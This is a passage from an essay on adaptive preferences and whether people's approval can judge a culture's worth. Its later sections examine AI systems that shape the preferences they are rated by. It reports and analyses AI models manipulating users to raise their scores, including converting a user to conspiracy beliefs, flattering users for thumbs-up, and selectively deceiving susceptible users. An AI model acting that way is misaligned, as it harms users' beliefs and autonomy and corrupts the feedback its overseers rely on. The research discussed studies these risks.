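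Voorhoeve assumes that nobody has coerced, oppressed or manipulated the man, so we cannot choose between the two judgements by finding a fault in how one of them arose. If we use his later values, we ignore his present interest in remaining someone who loves art, but if we use his present values, we will one day judge a contented banker by standards he has given up. Voorhoeve concludes that a public measure of welfare should instead use a list of goods that people with different values can recognise, such as health, leisure and success in their main projects.

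### Approval after the fact

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein wrote in *Nudge* (2008) that policies should make people better off "as judged by themselves". One way to apply this standard is to try a policy and then ask people what they think of it. Stockholm did this in 2006 with a trial of about seven months that charged drivers to enter or leave the inner city. Most residents opposed the charge before the trial. Afterward, a narrow majority in the city voted to keep it, and support kept growing in the following years.

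Asking people what they think of something new after they have tried it can correct for their fear of the untried. Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, thinks this fear makes democracies resist useful changes, because voters judge a project by the preferences they have before it happens. He thinks markets do better, since an entrepreneur can introduce a product that most people would have rejected and let them discover that they like it.

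But people may come to approve of whatever happens. L. A. Paul and Sunstein raised this problem in a 2019 paper. Suppose the official can enrol Mara's younger daughter in a school automatically, though Mara may withdraw her. If the girl goes, at thirty she will be a teacher and glad she went, and if she doesn't, she will be running a household and glad she stayed at home. She would approve of whichever decision the official made, so her approval cannot help him decide.

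Something similar may happen to whole countries. Von Weizsäcker (2012), in *Democracy, the Market, and Human Behaviour*, observes that the British, the Germans and the Swiss pay for health care in very different ways and all complain about their own systems. But he is confident that a large majority of voters in each country would reject a change to either of the other two systems. The three countries cannot all have the best system unless what is best differs from country to country.

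*The Desire Machine* considers an extreme case of the problem, an operation that makes a person want everything that actually happens. Afterwards she is never frustrated, and she has no motive to do anything. If her later desires are the right standard, she should have the operation. Accepting only changes that make a person's existing desires more coherent would avoid this conclusion, but it would wrongly rule out growing up, since hardly anyone's adult desires are just a more coherent version of what they wanted at five. *The Desire Machine* concludes that some things are more worth wanting than others, and that satisfying a desire does a person more good if its object is worth wanting. Anyone who accepts this has given up the idea that people's own judgement settles what is good for them.

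### Sequences of approved changes

Von Weizsäcker has tried to defend people's own judgement by looking at how they could get from one situation to another. Suppose a person in situation X would prefer situation Y. Her preferences are "adaptive" in his sense if she still prefers Y to X after she has moved to Y and got used to it.

Take a woman who can live either at home or at a boarding school and moves whenever she prefers the other place. There are four possibilities:

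| When used to home, she prefers | When used to school, she prefers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Home | School | She stays wherever she starts |
| School | School | She ends up at school |
| Home | Home | She ends up at home |
| School | Home | She moves back and forth forever |

Only the last pattern violates the definition. It is also the only one with a *cycle*, in which the woman approves of every change and ends up where she began. Von Weizsäcker's own example is a man who sells his piano for €500, misses it, and buys it back for €700. Someone then gives him €200. He welcomed each change, but he has what he had at the start.

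With only two options, the link between adaptive preferences and the absence of cycles follows almost directly from the definition. Von Weizsäcker proved it for all the combinations of goods a person might consume. He assumed, among other things, that people always want more of something and that their preferences change smoothly. Under these assumptions, sequences of approved changes never lead back to the start if and only if preferences are adaptive.

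This could help the official with the first row of the table, where the woman approves of either life once she has it. She would refuse to go straight from home to boarding school. But she might agree to an evening class, then prefer a day school once she was used to the class, and then boarding school once she was used to the day school. If preferences are adaptive and the other assumptions hold, no sequence of steps she approves of can also lead from boarding school back to home. Von Weizsäcker thinks boarding school is therefore better in one sense, although the woman at home would reject it.

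To reach that conclusion, he also assumes that people would rather follow a path of approved changes than stay where they are, even though they know their preferences will change on the way, provided they believe such paths never lead in a circle. He calls this the Improvement Axiom. Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, objects that this is plausible for learning the piano but not for taking up smoking. A smoker may want each additional cigarette more than the last, but few people would choose the whole path in advance.

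Vanberg also worries about how governments might use the theory. If boarding school is better for the woman, the official may be tempted to skip the steps and send her there, as a parent might force a child to practise the piano. Vanberg distinguishes serving people's true interests from letting them choose, and points out that someone who cares only about letting them choose does not need to know which option is better. The theory therefore concerns endorsement as evidence and gives the official no right to overrule the woman.

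Another difficulty is that the result does not carry over to every set of options. Suppose a woman can live in a village, a town or a city, with nothing in between, and that her ranking depends on where she lives:

| Where she lives | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village | Town | Village | City |
| Town | City | Town | Village |
| City | Village | City | Town |

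Her preferences are adaptive, because whenever she wants to move, she is still glad of the move once she is used to the new place. But she will move from the village to the town, from the town to the city, and from the city back to the village, approving of each move both before and after she makes it. Von Weizsäcker's assumptions exclude such cycles for goods that people can have in any amount. The official cannot rely on that guarantee when he compares cultures, because they don't come in amounts.

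In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, von Weizsäcker (2014) also links adaptive preferences to the legitimacy of institutions, and treats reasonably stable institutions as legitimate because they are stable. This is much less convincing, because people who are attached to whatever they have will keep a bad institution stable as well as a good one. He accepts elsewhere that a society may hold on to customs that serve it worse than the alternatives.

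### Choosing between the tests

The tests can go wrong in both directions, since people may approve of a harmful culture or reject a good one:

| Test | What it can expose | Why people might still approve of a harmful culture | Why people might reject a good one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing both lives | Approval that comes from familiarity | They have come to judge both lives by its standards | The other life has changed what they can enjoy |
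| New alternatives | Approval that depends on seeing no other way to live | They do not believe the alternatives are open to them | The alternatives look better than they are, or spoil the old life |
| Freedom to leave | Membership that depends on force | They would lose their families or could not earn a living | They misjudge life outside |
| Learning the origin | Approval that depends only on power | The same power has given them other reasons | They give up a sound belief because of how they got it |
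| Full information | Factual mistakes | Whoever applies the test has to guess what they would want | The guess is wrong in the other direction |
| Approval afterwards | Fear of the untried | They have got used to it | They have got used to something else |

Using several tests helps only if they do not all fail for the same reason. A thorough upbringing could lead Mara both to dismiss a new school and to shrug off the news of who taught her the rule, so passing both tests might show little more than passing one. The official would learn more if he opened a school near the district, made sure that girls who tried it could come home without disgrace, and later questioned both those who stayed on and those who went home. This would test whether the girls want the alternative, whether they can leave either life, and what people who know something of both lives think of them. School might still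 have changed the girls who stayed on, so he should pay particular attention to those who changed their minds after going home.

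## AI systems that shape the preferences they are judged by

The school in that trial would change the girls whose opinions the official was using to judge it. Companies that make AI systems have a similar difficulty, because they often judge a system by whether its users approve of what it does, and the system can affect what those users approve of. Suppose that Mara, who cannot read, gets a phone with a voice assistant and asks it about her daughters every evening. After a year she is very happy with its advice. This may be because it advised her well, or because it led her to value the kind of advice it gives.

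### Preferences as a target

Researchers call an AI system *aligned* when it acts according to people's values, which they often measure by people's preferences. But Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguished six things a system could follow: a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her choices reveal, the preferences she would ideally have, her interests, or her moral values. In Mara's case these may all differ. She might tell the assistant to teach her younger daughter only cooking and sewing, but she might want something else if she knew more about how educated girls fare. The girl's own interests might require something different again.

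Gabriel argued that a system cannot learn how to act well just by studying what people choose or believe, because people can be mistaken. But he did not want engineers to decide which morality is true and build it in. He thought the main task was to find fair principles that would receive "reflective endorsement" from people with very different moral beliefs. On this view, people endorse the rules for AI systems rather than what a system does for each of them. A sceptic can reply that people's sense of fairness also comes from their upbringing, which would weaken their endorsement as evidence that the principles are right. This objection is weaker against Gabriel's other reason for seeking endorsement, which is to avoid some people imposing their values on everyone else.

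Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that preferences should be the target at all. People construct their preferences from their values and reasons, influenced by the norms around them, and revise them as they learn and reflect. A system that matches someone's preferences today may therefore not match them next year, and it is unclear which preferences it should serve. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system should instead meet the standards of its social role, such as tutor or assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate those standards. For example, a tutor for Mara's daughter would have to teach well, whether or not this pleased Mara.

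Negotiating the standards doesn't remove the problem, because the people who negotiate them were also shaped by the culture they grew up in. The mothers of the district might agree that a good tutor for girls does not teach them to read. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that the daughters have a stake too, but the daughters may agree with their mothers.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe an incentive that arises even if a user's values never change. Suppose a designer scores an assistant on how well it carries out each request, and easy requests usually earn 5 points while hard ones earn 2. The assistant could raise its total by persuading its user to ask for easier things. They suggest designing systems that rank the possible results of each request but don't rank results of different requests against each other, so the assistant gains nothing by changing what the user asks for.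 They admit it is unclear how to build such systems at scale.

### A score that the system can change

In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions and learns to choose those that earn the highest total score. Designers usually treat the *reward function*, the rule that assigns the scores, as fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a model in which the system's actions can change the reward function.

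In slightly simplified notation, *s* is the situation, *a* is the system's action, and θ (theta) is the person's state of mind, which includes her preferences, beliefs and moods. The model has two main parts:

- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action *a* will lead to a new situation s′ and a new state of mind θ′.
- R(θ, s, a) is the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to action *a* in situation *s*.

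In an ordinary model there is only one θ, so adding up the scores is straightforward. Here the designer has to decide whose scores to add. Over three steps, scoring each action by the person's values at the time gives

R(θ₁, s₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, s₂, a₂) + R(θ₃, s₃, a₃),

while scoring every action by the values she started with gives

R(θ₁, s₁, a₁) + R(θ₁, s₂, a₂) + R(θ₁, s₃, a₃).

Carroll and colleagues show why this matters with the example of Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob does not want to see them, so each exposure scores –100 by his original values. But the first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each exposure scores +100 by his altered values. Suppose doing nothing always scores 0.

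| | Bob's values at the time | Scored by current values | Scored by original values | Scored by final values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First exposure | Original | –100 | –100 | +100 |
| Second exposure | Altered | +100 | –100 | +100 |
| Third exposure | Altered | +100 | –100 | +100 |
| Total | | +100 | –300 | +300 |

If the designer scores the system at each step by the values Bob holds at the time, the system loses 100 points at first, breaks even at the second exposure and comes out ahead at the third. A system that plans three steps ahead will therefore convert him. Carroll and colleagues think that systems that recommend videos or articles and learn from clicks over a long period are scored in nearly this way, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

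Planning less far ahead would protect Bob, since a single exposure scores –100, but it would not protect everyone. A misleading headline gets a click now and loses the user's trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead has an incentive to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues also prove that, in a simple class of cases where the change is permanent, a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to influence the person whenever this raises the long-run average score. Even a small gain is enough. If each later exposure earned only 1 point instead of 100, converting Bob would still produce a net gain by the 102nd exposure.

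Scoring by final values favours influence even more, because it ignores Bob's original objection. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual method of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people read two replies and choose the one they prefer. As with hindsight approval, the reader judges each reply after it has affected her, so she may choose one because it flatters her, sounds authoritative or hides something.

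Scoring by original values seems safer because it stops the system from converting Bob. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the designers recorded his values, then under the same rule the system should keep showing him conspiracies and draw him back in if he loses interest. Recording his values again every year might not help, because if the system has kept him in his beliefs, he will probably ask for more of the same. Likewise, an assistant that served the values Mara had at twenty would keep serving them if she changed her mind about schools at forty.

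Following a person's original values can also lead him to a life he hates. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it. A system that scores outcomes by his original ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him at it, however miserable he was.

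Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make influence look desirable. Suppose the official enrols Mara's younger daughter in a school. Each month there scores –100 by the values she learned at home, but the first month changes her values, and each month scores +100 by the new ones. Her table would be identical to Bob's. Many people would say that the system corrupted Bob and the school educated the girl, but the model does not distinguish the two cases. As with Elster's farm labourer, whoever uses the numbers has to decide on other grounds whether the person learned something.

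They compare eight ways of scoring and find that each either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious. Their own proposal is the most cautious. It lets a system act only in ways that every version of the person would consider at least as good as doing nothing. This rules out converting Bob, because the original Bob objects, but the only policy it then allows is to leave him alone. It would also stop the official from enrolling the girl.

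### Adding conditions

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think avoiding influence is neither possible nor desirable. They object that a rule like the last one would often recommend doing nothing, and they propose five conditions on how a system may change people. The system should not set people's short-term wants against their deeper values, and people should endorse the outcome on reflection. The system should not change their preferences too much or too fast, or make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

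In the second condition, Kanwal and Tran use *reflective endorsement* to mean that the person's dissatisfaction with what happened, judged from her state of mind at the end, stays below some limit. Bob would easily meet this condition because he is delighted by the end, so the other conditions have to protect him. Believing conspiracy theories presumably makes his factual beliefs worse, and his values may also have changed more than those conditions allow.

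If an assistant gave Mara a passion for expensive jewellery without telling her anything false, the only limits it might break are those on influence and inner conflict. To apply the limit on influence, Kanwal and Tran compare the person's preferences with those she would have developed under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The result depends heavily on the baseline. If it is Mara's life without the assistant, her upbringing counts as the neutral starting point, so an assistant that persuaded her to send her daughters to school might break the limit, while one that left her preferences as they were could not. Kanwal and Tran concede that leaving people alone is an inadequate baseline where discrimination or violence has shaped what they want.

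Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that much of the research on recommendation systems justifies these systems by their success in satisfying users' preferences, but has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. Ruan (2026) adds in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create.

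### What users rate highly

Bob is a made-up example, and whether real systems face the same incentives depends on how people rate replies that influence them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the replies of 11 AI models with those of people. The models affirmed what users had done about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments, 1,604 participants considered a personal conflict with the help of AI replies that either took their side or did not. In one experiment, they chatted with the AI about a conflict from their own lives.

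Participants who got the flattering replies became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated those replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Some of them may have been in the right, but the researchers assigned the replies at random, so this should have been equally common in both groups. The flattery itself seems to have caused these differences.

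*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports something similar for politics, from three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them to ones that challenged them, and short conversations with the agreeable chatbots made their opinions more extreme and more certain. They also thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. That looks like covert influence in Colburn's sense, because someone who thinks she has been talking to a neutral party will attribute her new confidence to the arguments.

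These experiments were short. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined ordinary use, through an automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality or her value judgements, or lead her to act against her values. Severe risks were rare, occurring in about one conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. But users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations that carried these risks than to others.

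When there were signs that the harm had actually happened, users who seemed to have adopted the model's value judgements, or to have acted on its advice against their own values, rated those conversations less favourably than usual. Some said they should have trusted their own intuition, but users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave good ratings. People may therefore notice more easily that a system has led them to act out of character than that it has misinformed them. The evidence is limited because few users rate their conversations, another AI model classified them, and people who never realised that their values had shifted would leave no sign of it.

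Training an AI system on users' ratings can make it more flattering. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days, after users complained that it praised almost anything they said. The company later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, which had probably weakened the safeguards against flattery. The update had done well in trials with a small number of users, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which models learned to manipulate users for better ratings. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else.

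Mara's assistant would probably get better ratings for agreeing with her about schools than for asking whether the neighbours had been fair to the girl who came back. Its makers could then learn very little from her satisfaction after a year about whether it had served her or her daughters.

### What the companies ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out how the company wants its models to behave. It accepts that people will rely on Claude, as long as they "would endorse on reflection" the way they do so. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can just give it to her, but that may not be right if she has said she wants to improve her own skills.

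The constitution also suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing a person in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing. This is close to Colburn's test for covert influence and, like that test, can miss influence that is open. An assistant could tell Mara openly that it agrees with her because she seems happier when it does, and she might be content with that.

OpenAI's guidelines put more weight on what people ask for. In October 2026, the company reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including human agency, that are founded on faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Within limits set by OpenAI, its models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest sign of it. This guards against a model putting its own judgement above Mara's, but it also gives the model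 less reason to question an instruction shaped by her upbringing.

Neither standard settles whether Mara's views before or after using an assistant should count. She would endorse her reliance on an agreeable assistant today, and might endorse it more warmly after a year of using it. Judging by her earlier views protects whatever values she already had, while judging by her later views lets the assistant influence the result by shaping them. The guidelines leave this to judgement, which may be reasonable, since people who advise their friends have no formula for it either.

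### Whether a culture could drift unnoticed

The same process might affect a whole culture. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI system seizing power. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to pass them on. A custom that ruined its community tended to disappear along with it, which put a rough limit on how harmful customs could become. If AI systems write most of the stories, choose what people see and keep them company, a custom could spread even if it does little good for the people who live by it.

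Kulveit and colleagues note that culture both reflects and shapes what people want, and that the modern Western idea of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies. They still think a culture's effect on people's welfare can be studied, so they do not accept the sceptical argument's first premise, that the way to judge a culture is by whether its members endorse it.

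Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that the loss of control over culture is "self-concealing". People notice when they cannot find work or when their votes stop mattering. But if AI systems change the values by which people judge their culture, it will seem to them that they simply want different things, and they may never feel that they have lost anything. Sahoo concludes that public consultations, boycotts and elections will not protect people, because all three rely on people noticing a harm and objecting to it.

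This is the sceptical argument about Mara with AI systems in place of her mother and aunts. It needs the same caution, because contentment that people would feel whether or not they had been captured is not evidence of capture. Sahoo's definition makes capture even harder to establish by requiring that people can no longer recognise what has happened. Objections then count as evidence that capture is incomplete, while a lack of objections is consistent with full capture. Sahoo offers no measurements of how often people are unable to recognise what has happened to them.

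One of Sahoo's own examples also counts against it. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot began presenting itself to some users as "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes threatening character. Reports of these conversations spread online and entered the training data of later models, some of which could easily be led into the same behaviour. Sahoo calls this small-scale capture. But users and journalists noticed Sydney at once, and Kulveit and colleagues report that companies now usually adjust their models to prevent similar characters.

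Sahoo's remedy supplements approval with four figures that governments would track, including the share of popular culture that people make and the share of their social time that they spend with other people. Someone who spends 21 hours a week talking with people and seven talking with AI systems would score 0.75 on the second. These figures could reveal a change that nobody complained about, but not whether it was bad. For example, a widow whose neighbours never visit might be better off talking to an AI assistant, even though this would lower the score.

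Citizens' assemblies would then decide what AI systems may do, preferably before companies release them, so that the systems haven't already influenced the people deciding. That timing makes sense for new products, but it is too late to apply it to recommendation systems, which by Sahoo's account have been shaping culture for years. An assembly might also choose to give AI systems more control over its culture. Sahoo would respect that choice and calls the result "a genuine tension without clean resolution".

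Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios of gradual loss of control, like that of Kulveit and colleagues, for treating people as onlookers. The scenarios include many processes that speed up the loss and hardly any that slow it down, although new technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over the use of AI, campaigners have gone on hunger strike against AI companies, and others have tried to corrupt training data. Jedlička also cites the psychological theory of *reactance*, which predicts that people who feel they are losing a freedom will try to get it back.

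Most of this resistance concerns jobs, pay and safety, where Sahoo agrees people can see the harm. The complaints about GPT-4o are more relevant, because those users objected to how a system treated them even though it was pleasant to them. Kanwal and Tran mention another useful case, a randomised study in which people stopped using Facebook before the 2018 American elections. The participants reported greater well-being and became less politically polarised. They also used Facebook less after the study ended, which suggests a few weeks without it had changed their opinion of it.

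People can be just as quick to defend a system that pleases them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost something like a friend, and the company soon restored it for paying customers. Jedlička expects some people to grow attached to AI companions and others to turn against them, and accepts that current protests against the technology are too small to stop its spread. Kulveit and colleagues could also reply that noticing the problem is not enough, because each company and government may feel that it has to keep up with its rivals even if most people would prefer to slow down.

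The people who complained about GPT-4o, or felt better without Facebook, remembered advisers who disagreed with them and evenings without a screen, so they had something to compare these products with. Sahoo's argument is more plausible for a child who has talked to an agreeable assistant since she learned to speak. Like Mara with school, she would never have wanted the alternative, in her case an adviser who disagreed with her, so she would not miss it.
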